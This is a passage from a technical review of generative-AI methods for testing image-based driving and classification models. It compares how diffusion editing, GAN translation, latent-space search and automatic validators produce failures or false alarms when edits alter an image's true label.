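where a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise level rises. Small and faint details disappear under the noise first, and the generator has to invent them again.

ControlNet, the diffusion model that removes the noise, takes an edge map as an extra guide. The edge map marks where brightness changes sharply in the original simulator image, such as at the borders of the road. It replaces the mask in this step. Without the mask, the road can darken at night, but it can also change shape. A kerb in deep shadow may have no visible edge, so the map would not keep it in place.

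Baresi and colleagues set the noise level to 50%. Higher noise or weaker guidance from the edges changed the pictures too much and risked losing the road. The validator rejected 12% of the images made at 50% noise, while people rated this kind the most realistic of the three.

*A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) tests DAVE-2 on Udacity images that Stable Diffusion XL has altered at a strength of only 0.2. This more cautious setting preserves more of the original image, but the change may be too slight to resemble new weather. The generator also receives a list of visual flaws to avoid, such as "distorted" and "cartoonish", but the list doesn't mention where the road runs.

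### Training a CycleGAN on the edited images

None of the three strategies is fast enough to edit every frame during a simulated drive. Baresi and colleagues therefore trained CycleGANs to imitate the diffusion models, a technique called knowledge distillation. For each condition and strategy, they trained one CycleGAN on 2,000 simulator images and their edited versions for ten epochs, or passes through the data. They kept the version of each CycleGAN whose output had the best FID against the diffusion images. Training each CycleGAN took a little over four hours of graphics-card time.

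The trained CycleGAN takes 12 milliseconds per frame. A 2,000-step test run with it took 16.0 minutes, compared with 15.7 minutes without editing and 53 to 77 minutes with the diffusion models. Successive frames also match better, because the network adds no fresh noise and similar input frames give similar outputs.

During the drive, however, the CycleGAN has neither a mask nor an edge map, and it redraws the whole frame, including the road that the inpainting left unchanged. The training images make it less likely to change the road's shape. DeepRoad's sunny and snowy sets showed different roads, but here the edited set is made from the simulator set, so both contain the same bends in the same proportions. The CycleGAN therefore does not need to add or remove bends to match the sets, which also makes choosing by FID less risky. It could still swap one bend for another, so the validator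 also checks frames during the drive.

Since the images came in matched pairs, a paired translator like pix2pix could have been used instead, and it might have kept more of the content. But the diffusion model can generate quite different trees beside two nearly identical stretches of road, and a network trained to reproduce both versions would probably blur the trees.

### Which conditions to test

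Baresi and colleagues left out snow and rain because reduced grip can require different driving. This left 52 conditions, including weather, seasons, times of day, landscapes and cities.

The exclusion is not entirely consistent, because "winter" stayed on the list and a winter prompt can easily produce snow. The simulator uses dry-road friction whatever the image shows, so a car that stays on the road in a winter scene might not do so on real snow.

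Fog, dust storms and darkness also stayed on the list. A model that slows down in these conditions still passes, because the test counts only collisions and lane departures.

To choose among the 52 conditions, the team trained a variational autoencoder on the driving models' training images and measured how well it reconstructed the edited ones. They picked three conditions whose images it reconstructed well (sunny, summer, afternoon), three in between (autumn, desert, winter) and three whose images it reconstructed badly (dust storm, forest, night).

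### 600 failures in 108 drives

Baresi and colleagues tested DAVE-2, Chauffeur, Epoch and a newer model built on a vision transformer, a network that relates distant parts of an image to one another. They ran each of the four models under every combination of nine conditions and three strategies, for a total of 108 drives of 2,000 steps each. The table shows the total collisions and lane departures across all four models.

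| Strategy | Images rejected | Familiar conditions | In between | Unfamiliar conditions | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing by instruction | 48% | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Repainting | under 1% | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Repainting and refining | 12% | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

These closed-loop tests need no steering label, but an edit that changes the road's shape can still cause a false alarm, because the model steers from the edited image while the car drives on the simulated road. If the image shows a left bend where the simulated road is straight, a model that steers correctly for the image leaves the lane, and the tester wrongly counts a failure.

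That is a reason to be careful with the 411 failures from editing by instruction. Baresi and colleagues call this strategy the most effective, and attribute its success to its less realistic images, which may mislead the models, and to its greater distance from the training data. In unfamiliar conditions, the autoencoder's error was 0.218 for these images, compared with about 0.08 for the other two strategies. But editing by instruction also does the least to preserve the road, and any bad images the validator misses will raise its failure count, so the 189 failures from the other two strategies are better evidence against the driving models.

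The team reports about 20 times as many failures with the edited scenery as with the simulator's own weather and times of day, which produced 31. This ratio compares totals, so it depends on how many drives went into each. Without editing by instruction, the ratio falls to about six.

Steering smoothness was a poor guide to safety. On the instruction-edited images of unfamiliar conditions, Epoch failed 80 times, in 87.5% of the track's 40 sectors, even though it steered much more smoothly than usual. A model can steer smoothly because it hardly responds to the image. The transformer model's steering became more than three times as jerky on the same kind of images, but it failed only 24 times.

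The team also trained the driving models further on a mixture of original and edited images. In the simulator's own conditions, failures fell by 35% on average, and by up to 82% in fog. The simulator renders its fog without a diffusion model, so the weaknesses found with edited images do not seem to be limited to those images. Some of the gain may come from the additional training itself rather than from the edited images.

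### Red lights in CARLA

In a smaller trial, Baresi and colleagues used CARLA to test InterFuser in city traffic. InterFuser combines three camera views with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Protecting only the road would not be enough in a city, so the team added pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights to the mask and applied the validator to each of these classes too.

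Over ten scenarios, InterFuser committed no violations on the unedited images, but with edited scenery it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles. Editing all three views with diffusion models took 3.4 to 11.4 seconds per step, which lengthened a 17-minute run to as much as eight hours. With the distilled CycleGAN, the run took 20 minutes.

Some of the 25 red-light violations may be caused by the image editing rather than by InterFuser. The inpainting mask preserves the colour of the traffic lights, but the CycleGAN then redraws the frame and could turn a red lamp a few pixels wide grey or green. The validator would miss this change because it compares which pixels belong to a traffic light, but not their colour. Inspecting the frames before each violation would show whether the light was still red.

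The sensor data may also conflict, because the edits change only the camera images. If the prompt replaces a row of buildings with a forest, the lidar still measures flat walls. Baresi and colleagues argue that protecting the important objects keeps the sensors consistent, which is true for cars and pedestrians but not for the background.

### DILLEMA's route through a caption

People chose the conditions in those experiments, whereas *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to choose them based on a written description of the image. In one example, DILLEMA turns a cloudy street into a snowy one. The street comes from SHIFT, a computer-rendered driving dataset whose labels are pixel masks. The edit takes five steps, any of which can leave the final image not matching its label.

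1. A captioning model describes the picture: "A road with two cars during cloudy weather." DILLEMA requests several sentences to capture more of the scene. A pedestrian whom the caption omits will be missing from all the later texts.
2. A language model lists the parts of the caption that can change without affecting the label. The prompt states the task, since a segmentation mask allows fewer changes than a class label. Here "cloudy" can change. If the model also listed "two", the mask would no longer fit.
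3. The language model suggests replacements, such as "snowy" or "sunset". Deep snow could bury the kerb, and replacing "car" with "truck" would make the mask wrong if it has a separate class for trucks.
4. The language model writes the new caption: "A road with two cars during snowy weather." It rewrites the whole sentence to avoid contradictions like a desert covered in snow, but it may drop or add an object while doing so.
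5. ControlNet draws a new picture from the new caption and an edge map of the original.

The last step is the riskiest because the generator gets no colours or textures from the original image. A pedestrian is reduced to a narrow upright outline, which could also be a post. If the first step also left the pedestrian out of the caption, nothing in the input identifies the outline as a person. This may be why people who checked the driving images found pedestrians less well preserved than roads and vehicles.

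A tester with labelled seeds can close part of this gap. The label lists every object and its position, so the tester can add missing pedestrians to the caption. Some versions of ControlNet also take a class mask instead of an edge map, and the mask would specify that the narrow shape is a person.

DILLEMA redraws every pixel, so a model may fail because the picture looks synthetic rather than because it shows snow, as Baresi and colleagues acknowledge. One control is to generate a picture from the original caption, which describes cloudy weather. If the segmentation model already does worse on that picture than on the original image, snow isn't the only cause. Equal results would be reassuring but not conclusive. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) found with ten ControlNet generators that a model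 can give matching outputs on a real and a generated scene while relying on different parts of the picture.

The driving experiment took 24 hours on one graphics card for 10,000 images, or about nine seconds per image.

### SeFaR and requirements in plain language

Newer editing models follow instructions more closely, and Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, use one to change a single feature at a time. Their framework, SeFaR, starts from a requirement with a precondition and a postcondition. For example, if a vehicle is in the same lane within 10 metres ahead, the car must not accelerate. For a seed x that meets the requirement, SeFaR changes a feature f that should be irrelevant, such as the colour of the vehicle ahead, and expects

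$$\phi_x(\Delta(x,f)) \Rightarrow \phi_y(N(\Delta(x,f)))$$

where Δ is the edit, N is the model under test, φ_x is the precondition and φ_y is the postcondition. This is a metamorphic relation that fixes only the part of the output that the requirement mentions.

A domain expert first arranges the features in a tree. "Vehicle in front" branches into type and colour, and colour branches into values such as black, green and blue. The editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, receives the seed, a description of the change and a list of unwanted changes. A second model then compares each failing image with its seed and describes the differences. SeFaR groups similar descriptions, such as "blue" and "dark blue", and focuses the next round on the most frequent groups. This process found that teal vehicles caused failures, although teal was not in the tree.

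The tests covered a driving model trained on CARLA images, a detector for a NASA rover, and a segmentation model for rocks on Mars. There were 1,000 images per feature, ten from each of 100 seeds. On average, 16.3% of the tests failed. The driving model broke the "do not accelerate" rule in 39.7% of tests when the vehicle ahead was changed to green, compared with 11.3% when it was changed to blue and 10.5% when it was changed to a truck. Changing it to a green truck led to violations in 25.5% of tests, so the effects of colour and vehicle type are not additive.

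The 16.3% figure is too high an estimate of how often such edits cause failures, because Mozumder and colleagues dropped several requirement-feature combinations that had produced no failures in the first round.

The team checked the edits with separate classifiers or, for Mars, a model that answers questions about images. By this check, the precondition was intact in 93.4% of images on average. The lowest figure was 71.4%, for changes in tree density when the precondition was a green light and a clear lane. After looking at samples, Mozumder and colleagues concluded that the classifier was too strict. They also mention that the green light was sometimes hard to see in the seed itself, which makes such a seed a poor test of a rule about green lights even if the edit is good.

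SeFaR's search does not use these checks. It assumes that the precondition still holds and records a failure whenever the model violates the postcondition. If every image that failed the check (6.6% of images) was also recorded as a failure, these images would make up about 40% of the reported failures. The true share is probably smaller, because the classifiers make mistakes and the model will have satisfied the postcondition on some of these images. Running the check before counting failures would remove this uncertainty.

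An edited image can also meet the precondition but no longer match its label. Suppose the requirement is to accelerate at a green light when no vehicle is close ahead, and editing the background adds a pedestrian to the crossing. The precondition still holds, but accelerating is now wrong.

Background changes produced the most striking result. The driving model should not steer left when the car is in the leftmost lane and away from an intersection, but it did so on 90% of the images with a new background. Images that no longer met these conditions can't explain most of the violations, since about nine in ten passed the check for them. Edits that made the road curve left could explain them, because the car would then need to steer left while still meeting the conditions. The road looked unchanged in the samples that Mozumder and colleagues inspected for another requirement, so this explanation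 is less likely but still possible.

### Editors and video generators built for driving

*HorizonWeaver* (2026), an editor for driving scenes, names unwanted changes as one of two main weaknesses of existing editors. It reports up to 45.5% smaller pixel differences than other recent models, and higher similarity on two sets of image features. These scores cover whole images, so losing a distant pedestrian would barely change them. *SceneCrafter* (2025) edits the views of several cameras at once and measures whether they agree in three dimensions, but they would still agree if a pedestrian had vanished from all of them.

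*LangDriveCTRL* (2025) compares its editor with other systems, including NVIDIA's Cosmos, on 30 scenes from Waymo's public dataset. The paper is mainly about editing vehicles, so it selects scenes with few pedestrians. Its results therefore give little evidence about whether any of these systems preserves pedestrians.

Video generators avoid the mismatch between separately edited frames. In AutoMT, Liang and colleagues add an object to one frame with a diffusion model that repaints only a masked area. VISTA, a driving video model, then generates the following frames from the edited frame and the car's speed. Because VISTA also generates the road in those frames, the steering angles from the original recording may no longer apply, so a tester can compare the predictions of the model under test with each other but cannot safely reuse the old labels.

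Larger generators can create a whole drive from a description of the scene. Waymo (2026) announced a world model (a network that predicts how a scene develops) that produces both camera and lidar data. Engineers can specify the road layout, traffic lights and other road users, and change the weather or time of day with a prompt. Wayve's *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a multi-camera video generator with similar inputs.

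With these systems, the label comes from the requested layout. If an engineer places a cyclist 20 metres ahead, the label records a cyclist at that position, and it is wrong whenever the generator leaves the cyclist out. Waymo's announcement illustrates the controls with video clips but does not report how often the generated scene matches the request.

The trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International reports Wayve's claim that the rejection rate of synthetic tests fell fivefold with GAIA-3, the successor to GAIA-2. That could be a drop from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%, and tests can be rejected for reasons other than an image no longer matching its label.

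Baresi and colleagues (2024) object to testing whole vehicles in generated worlds. Such a generator has to predict how the car moves as well as what the camera sees, and if it has learned the physics badly, it can show a collision that would not happen. Their method leaves the physics to the simulator. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve reports that early GAIA-3 tests closely match real driving results.

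There is no agreed way to settle such claims. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) finds no standard measures for the quality of generated driving scenarios. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use.

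## Searching for images on which the model fails

Most altered images do not make the model under test fail. In SeFaR's experiments, for example, the models passed about five tests in six. A tester can find failures faster by using the model's outputs to choose which images to alter next. The tester makes several versions of an image, keeps those for which the model assigns the lowest confidence to the right answer, and alters these again. However, this procedure is also more likely than random alteration to produce images whose label has changed.

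### A genetic search over latent vectors

Kang, Feldt and Yoo developed an early search of this kind in *SINVAD* (2020). Their tool encodes a real image with a variational autoencoder, then changes the latent vector instead of the pixels to search for images on which a classifier fails.

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) uses one search method to compare a variational autoencoder, a GAN and a diffusion model. The search is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates, combines the best ones and changes the results at random.

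1. The generator turns a latent vector into a seed image of a known class, such as the house number 3. If the classifier gets the seed wrong, the search drops it.
2. Small random changes to the seed's vector give a population of 25 vectors.
3. The generator makes an image from each vector, and the classifier returns its confidence in every class. The search then computes each image's fitness.
4. The ten vectors with the lowest fitness survive.
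5. Crossover produces 15 new vectors. It cuts two survivors at the same random point and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other.
6. Mutation adds random noise to each new vector.
7. Clamping moves any number that is now outside the range observed during the generator's training back to the nearest limit.

Steps 3 to 7 repeat until the classifier gives a wrong answer or 250 rounds have passed. The fitness of an image x is

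$$F(x) = \sigma_{exp}(x) - \max_{i \neq exp} \sigma_i(x)$$

where σ_exp is the classifier's confidence in the expected class and σ_i its confidence in another class i. Fitness is close to 1 when the classifier is sure of the expected class, and negative when it prefers another.

The mutation is

$$z' = z + \delta\,\varepsilon$$

where z is the latent vector, ε is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution and δ is the step size. If a round brings no improvement, δ doubles. After an improvement it returns to its initial value.

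### One step with numbers

The latent vectors in the study had between 100 and 16,384 numbers, but four are enough to show a step. Suppose the seed is a 3, the limits are −3 and 3, δ is 0.2, and two of the survivors are

- A = (0.9, −1.2, 2.9, 0.3), with a fitness of 0.35
- B = (0.7, −1.0, 2.6, 0.6), with a fitness of 0.42

Crossover cuts A and B after the third number and joins the start of A to the end of B, which gives (0.9, −1.2, 2.9, 0.6). If the random numbers for the mutation are (0.5, −1.0, 1.5, −0.5), the search multiplies them by 0.2 and adds the results to this vector, giving (1.0, −1.4, 3.2, 0.5). Clamping then reduces 3.2 to 3.0.

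The generator makes an image from the new vector (1.0, −1.4, 3.0, 0.5). The classifier's confidence is 0.52 for "3", 0.31 for "8" and less for every other digit, so the fitness is 0.52 − 0.31 = 0.21. This is better than either parent's fitness, so the vector will probably survive into the next round. If a later image gets 0.44 for "3" and 0.47 for "8", its fitness is −0.03, and the search stops and reports a failure.

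This procedure does not limit the distance from the seed. Clamping only limits each number separately, so a vector can stay within the limits and still be quite unlike any in training. A typical vector of 100 standard normal numbers has a length of about 10, but one with every number at the limit of 3 has a length of 30. Even a small initial step can become large, because it doubles after each round without improvement, and ten such rounds multiply it by 1,024.

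### Why the search finds changed labels

The fitness function uses only the classifier's confidences, which may be the same for a true failure and a false alarm:

| Image | Confidence in "3" | Confidence in "8" | Fitness | What a person sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | a 3 |
| Result of one search | 0.44 | 0.47 | −0.03 | a slanted 3 |
| Result of another search | 0.44 | 0.47 | −0.03 | an 8 |

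The classifier is wrong in the second row and right in the third, where the search still uses 3 as the expected label. Fitness also falls steadily as the image changes from a 3 to an 8, because a good classifier becomes less confident in "3" as the loops close. The search therefore follows this path as readily as one towards a real error.

This could still happen with a perfect classifier. Every reported failure would then be a false alarm, because the fitness would become negative exactly when the picture turned into another digit.

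Searching a generator's latent space can easily change an image's class, because the smoothness that keeps the images plausible also allows one class to turn gradually into another. Random pixel noise hardly ever turns a 3 into an 8, but a generator trained on all ten digits may have a smooth path between them, with a clean picture at most points along it.

Even rare label changes matter, because the search makes so many images. If one mutation in a hundred turns the 3 into an 8, independently of the others, a tester who makes 100 random images gets about one false alarm. A search that makes 25 new images in its first round has a 22% chance of producing such an 8 in that round. If the classifier recognises it as an 8, the search stops and reports it as its only result for that seed.

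The same thing would happen with a pedestrian detector. If fitness is the detector's confidence that the labelled box contains a person, erasing the person is a very effective way to lower it.

### How many reported failures were true

Maryam and colleagues tested classifiers on five tasks: handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), house numbers (SVHN), small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), and two classes, teddy bears and pizzas, from the large photograph collection ImageNet. They tried 100 seeds for each generator and task, and ran each search with two initial step sizes, one ten times the other.

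They then showed the failing images to 364 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two people looked at each image and either chose its class or said it didn't belong to the task. The table gives the number of reported failures, how many of these images were valid, and how many of the valid ones kept the seed's label.

| Task and step | Variational autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
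| Digits, small | 4 → 2 → 2 | 8 → 6 → 5 | 44 → 20 → 6 |
| Digits, large | 99 → 73 → 36 | 96 → 67 → 42 | 87 → 35 → 12 |
| House numbers, small | 33 → 17 → 7 | 36 → 11 → 5 | 66 → 26 → 15 |
| House numbers, large | 66 → 26 → 8 | 83 → 30 → 15 | 95 → 22 → 4 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 32 → 17 → 5 | 46 → 21 → 4 | 78 → 47 → 29 |
| CIFAR-10, large | 39 → 12 → 4 | 69 → 22 → 5 | 87 → 54 → 37 |
| Teddy bears, small | 14 → 11 → 9 | 85 → 63 → 23 | 86 → 79 → 39 |
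| Teddy bears, large | 14 → 14 → 9 | 85 → 71 → 23 | 87 → 82 → 46 |
| Pizzas, small | 25 → 23 → 21 | 87 → 77 → 36 | 71 → 70 → 65 |
| Pizzas, large | 25 → 20 → 15 | 99 → 86 → 44 | 73 → 73 → 63 |

Altogether, the searches reported 1,819 failures, of which 1,177 were on valid images and only 634 (35%) on label-preserving ones. Counting only reported failures can make a less successful search look better. The GAN search on house numbers with large steps reported 83 failures, of which 30 were on valid images and 15 on label-preserving ones. The diffusion search on pizzas with small steps reported 71, of which 65 were on label-preserving images.

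These counts of true failures are minimums. The team kept an image only if both people judged it valid, so one of them may have recognised some of the 53 GAN images dropped at this stage. A house number 32 pixels wide can be hard to read even in a real photograph.

The search probably worked well on pizzas for two reasons. First, a small change of shape can turn one digit into another, but no familiar class is that close to a pizza. Second, the ImageNet classifier was the weakest of the four, at 75% accuracy compared with 99.5% for digits, so a search could often reach a real error before the picture changed class. House numbers don't fit the second explanation, because their classifier was less accurate than the one for digits but they had the lowest share of true failures.

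No generator was best everywhere. The GAN found the most true failures on digits. On CIFAR-10 with large steps, the diffusion model found 37, about seven times the GAN's 5. The paper's text gives "32×", which is apparently the difference rather than the ratio. The autoencoder often had a high share of true failures on ImageNet, but from very few usable seeds (14 of 100 for teddy bears). With large steps, those seeds needed 1.4 rounds on average, so the classifier must already have been close to failing on them. Maryam and colleagues say the autoencoder's images are of poorer quality on such complex tasks.

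The diffusion model is also much slower. A full search generates 6,250 images, in 250 rounds of 25. At the speeds the team measured for house numbers, this would take about 11 seconds with the GAN and just over two hours with the diffusion model, if the diffusion model makes one image at a time.

Maryam and colleagues conclude that larger steps save time without clearly harming validity or labels. The totals mostly support this. Large steps raised reported failures from 715 to 1,104 and true failures from 271 to 363, so the share of true failures fell only from 38% to 33%. But for the diffusion model on house numbers, true failures fell from 15 to 4 while reported failures rose from 66 to 95.

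### Seeds that nobody labelled

Some of the false alarms may have come from bad seeds. The autoencoder's seeds are real test images with known labels. For the GAN and the diffusion model, the search draws a random latent vector, requests a class through a class code or a text prompt, and accepts the image as a seed if the classifier assigns it that class. Nobody checks that the image shows the requested class. If the search requests a 3 and the GAN produces a smudge that the classifier labels as a 3, the smudge becomes a seed, and the search counts any other label on a similar smudge as a failure. A tester can avoid this by starting from encoded photographs or by having someone look at the seeds before the search.

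The prompt also had less influence during the search, because Stable Diffusion's text guidance scale was 1.4 for the mutated images and 3.5 for the seeds. The paper gives preserving the label during mutation as one reason for the lower scale, but by its own description, a lower scale makes the label less likely to be preserved. Repeating the search at 3.5 would show how many labels were lost because of the lower scale.

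### TACTIC's search for difficult weather

A search can preserve the label by varying only things that should not affect it. *Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2021) does this for steering models with a tool called TACTIC. The tool uses MUNIT, the image translator that splits a picture into a content code and a style code. TACTIC keeps the content code fixed and searches for a style of rain, snow, night or sunshine in which the model steers differently.

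A style applies to every seed, so the whole drive has one kind of weather. TACTIC starts with a random style vector s, makes a changed copy, renders all 5,614 frames of Udacity's test recording in both styles and keeps the style with the higher fitness. It repeats this until 100 attempts in a row bring no improvement. The team searched for four styles per condition, and each took about 15 hours.

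The fitness, which this search maximises, has two parts:

$$F(s) = C(s) + \frac{D(s)}{1 + D(s)}$$

D is the average change in the predicted steering angle between the original frames and the rendered ones. C measures neuron coverage and is meant to make the failures more varied. In the version used for the main results, C is the share of neuron outputs outside the range seen in training that this style is the first to trigger.

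If D is in degrees, an average change of 4 degrees adds 0.8 to the fitness and a change of 9 degrees adds only 0.9, so coverage can matter more once the steering is already bad. But neurons can leave their usual range either because the weather is unusual or because the image is invalid. Maryam and colleagues mention earlier evidence that higher neuron coverage may lead to invalid images.

As in DeepRoad, the label is the model's own prediction on the original frame, and the model fails if its prediction changes by more than a set bound. The table gives results for Dave-orig, an open-source version of DAVE-2, as shares of the 22,456 images generated with four styles. The "best random styles" come from a search that uses the same fitness function but tries unrelated styles instead of improving one.

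| Condition | Random styles, over 10° | Best random styles, over 10° | TACTIC, over 10° | TACTIC, over 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunshine | 6% | 6% | 12% | 0% |
| Rain | 7% | 16% | 44% | 3% |
| Snow by day | 16% | 43% | 60% | 1% |
| Night | 13% | 71% | 83% | 19% |
| Snow at night | 33% | 86% | 93% | 54% |

The search clearly finds styles that change the model's steering, but the reason for the change is less clear. When a style changes the steering by more than 10 degrees on 93% of frames, the model may be very bad at driving in snow at night, or the images may be too dark for anyone to see the road.

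MUNIT should keep the road in the content code, but its losses don't guarantee this. The paper cites five YouTube videos, apparently one per condition, including both of DeepRoad's videos. With so little variety, the style code can absorb features of one particular road. The search can then favor styles that include these features, since a style that blurs the lane markings will change the steering more than one that only adds snowflakes.

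In TACTIC's survey, 34 students and practitioners compared generated images with real ones and chose the real one as more realistic in a little over half of the pairs. They also named the weather in each generated image. They were not asked whether the road had stayed in the same place, so the survey doesn't settle whether the images preserve their labels.

The 22,456 images use only four style vectors. If one of the four hides the road, up to a quarter of the images are false alarms. Having so few styles also makes this problem easy to check for, because a person who looks at a few dozen frames in each style will notice if one regularly hides the road.

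### Rainy streets without cars

Another team later found this kind of problem when it used TACTIC on a segmentation model. In *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations*, Attaoui, Pastore and Briand (2024) rendered 220 Cityscapes photographs in each of TACTIC's five conditions and measured the overlap between the car pixels that the model found and those in the original mask. The median overlap was 0.8 to 0.9 in sunshine, night and snow at night, but 0.1 in rain and snow by day. The team could see no cars in the pictures for these last two conditions.

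A tester who trusted the scores would have concluded that the model couldn't detect cars in rain. The tool was originally used for steering, where the label often stays correct even if a car goes missing, and it had not been built for these photographs. Even so, the content code should have preserved the cars, because they are part of an image's content.

The published figures are also inconsistent. The summary for TACTIC gives an average overlap of 0.81 over 1,100 images, which is all five conditions. The averages for the separate conditions are 0.78, 0.80, 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10, which would give an overall average of 0.52. The summary average presumably leaves out the two conditions without cars, although the image count includes them.

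### DESIGNATE's search in a simulator

Attaoui and colleagues compared TACTIC with their own tool, DESIGNATE, which starts from the label instead of a photograph. Its search chooses a position and direction for a car in AirSim, a driving simulator. AirSim returns the view from there as a pixel mask, and a GAN called Pix2PixHD turns the mask into a photorealistic street image. Pix2PixHD and the segmentation model, DeepLabV3, were both trained on the Cityscapes dataset.

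Because the mask is the label, the search can turn the camera or move it to another street, which no weather translator can do, and the label will still be correct for the simulated scene. But the GAN may leave out a car that the mask contains. A model that correctly finds no car in the image then gets an overlap of 0, which is the best possible result for a search that minimizes overlap.

Steering labels would carry a further risk. A mask with a single class for the whole road omits the lane markings, so the GAN generates its own, and the simulator's steering angle may no longer match the generated image.

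DESIGNATE searches for images with a low overlap for cars that also differ from those it has already found. It measures difference by comparing ResNet50 features instead of pixels, because turning the camera slightly changes nearly every pixel but hardly changes the scene. Its genetic algorithm, NSGA-II, ranks an image highly if no other image is better on both measures. A run with 12 candidates and 100 generations makes about 1,200 images.

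The tool discards scenes with no car pixels or with cars over 40% of the picture, and positions off the road. It also has a filter for bad drawings, based on the observation that DeepLabV3 usually does better on the GAN's picture than on the simulator's. If its overlap on the GAN's picture is lower by more than 0.1, DESIGNATE assumes that the GAN has made a mistake and rejects the image. Some invented cases show where this goes wrong:

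| What the GAN did | Overlap, simulator's picture | Overlap, GAN's picture | Difference | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out a nearby car | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 | rejects a bad image |
| Left out a distant car | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | accepts a false alarm |
| Drew a nearby car well, but the model misses most of it | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | rejects a true failure |

Like DeepTest's check on rotated images, the filter uses the model under test to decide whether the label is still correct.

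The team ran each method ten times. The table below shows the results for city streets and, for comparison, the overlap for real Cityscapes photographs. A quarter of the images in each row score at or below the figure in the last column.

| Images | Median overlap | Average overlap | Lowest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Random positions, drawn by the GAN | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
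| DESIGNATE without the GAN | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| DESIGNATE | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| DESIGNATE, searching only for low overlap | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.00 |

The images the GAN generates from random positions are about as hard for the model as real photographs. The search lowers the average overlap from 0.69 to 0.54. Searching only for low overlap lowers it further, but the resulting images are more alike.

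In at least a quarter of DESIGNATE's images, the model identified no car pixels correctly, giving an overlap of 0. Such an image passes the filter only if the overlap on the simulator's picture was at most 0.1, so the model had already missed nearly everything in these scenes. Distant cars are an obvious possible cause, because a scene needs only one car pixel to qualify.

Attaoui and colleagues report, in discussing another search tool, that distant cars disappear when the GAN generates the image. Some of the zeros may therefore be correct answers on streets where the GAN drew no car. The published results don't give the size of the cars, and nobody compared a sample of the final images with their masks. Requiring a minimum number of car pixels would remove many of the doubtful cases. Retraining on the images improved the model on real photographs, which the team presents as evidence that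 the images are useful, but this doesn't show how many of the failures were real.

In a second experiment, a model that recognises sand and rocks on Mars scored lowest on images from DESIGNATE without the GAN, with a median overlap of 0.32, compared with 0.49 for the full tool and 0.64 for random positions. Attaoui and colleagues attribute this to their Mars simulator's crude images, on which a model trained on real photographs is likely to fail wherever the search puts the camera, so they don't count it as a better result.

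## Checking automatically whether the label survived

A search can generate images much faster than a person can check them, so testers first run a validator and score the model under test only on the images the validator accepts. Most validators use one of three measures. One compares the generated image with its seed by measuring how much their segmentation masks differ. The other two are the image's distance from the training photographs and an autoencoder's error in reconstructing it, neither of which involves the seed.

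### Distance from the training photographs

DeepRoad includes a validator as well as a generator. Zhang and colleagues built the validator for use on the road, so that a car could reject images unlike those its steering model was trained on and hand control to the driver. The validator compares 600 new images with 600 training photographs in three steps.

1. VGGNet, a network trained to classify photographs, turns each image into two lists of features. One describes what appears where. The other records which features occur together anywhere in the image, which captures textures such as snow.
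2. Principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which data vary most, reduces the two lists to three numbers per image.
3. The validator measures the distance from each new image to the training photographs and averages the 100 smallest distances.

It accepts an image x if

$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{100} d_k(x) < \theta$$

where d_k is the distance to the k-th nearest training photograph and θ is the threshold.

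The team tried this on real photographs only. With a threshold of 2.5, the validator rejected all the rainy images, 85% of the snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. Apart from the rejected sunny images, these results suit a warning system. But the validator is unsuitable for choosing snow test images, because it would reject most of the good ones for showing snow.

A tester could instead compare the generated images with real snowy photographs. A short distance would suggest that an image looks like real snow, but the tester is unlikely to detect one missing pedestrian from three numbers that summarize a whole street.

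### Reconstruction error and its threshold

DAIV (Distribution-Aware Input Validation) and SelfOracle both train a variational autoencoder on the training images of the model under test. Both reject an image if the autoencoder reconstructs it poorly, but they set the threshold for rejection differently, as Riccio and Tonella explain.

DAIV needs a second set of images that don't belong to the task. For a classifier of handwritten digits, these are pictures of clothing. DAIV scores each image in both sets by how faithfully the autoencoder rebuilds it, then tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates the sets. The choice of the second set therefore affects which images pass. Suppose digits score between 60 and 100 and clothes between 0 and 50. Any threshold between 50 and 60 separates them perfectly, but a slightly noisy image of a 5 that scores 55 may pass or fail depending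 on which threshold DAIV keeps.

SelfOracle needs only the training images. It fits a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve for positive numbers, to the autoencoder's errors E on those images. The tester then chooses the share r of ordinary images that the validator may wrongly reject, and the threshold θ follows from

$$\Pr(E > \theta) = r$$

With r = 1%, the validator rejects one ordinary image in a hundred. Riccio and Tonella set r to 0.01%, so their version of SelfOracle rejects only images with very large errors.

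### Two validators against 220 people

Riccio and Tonella tested both validators on images from five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz alter pixels, for example by adding noise or changing the brightness. SINVAD and Feature Perturbations change numbers inside a generative model. DeepJanus converts a digit into a line drawing and moves the points that define its strokes.

Each generator made 100 images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 100 of house numbers (SVHN), all from seeds showing a 5. All except DeepJanus also made 20 images from pizza seeds in ImageNet. The classifier under test gave every image a different label from its seed's, so each was a reported failure.

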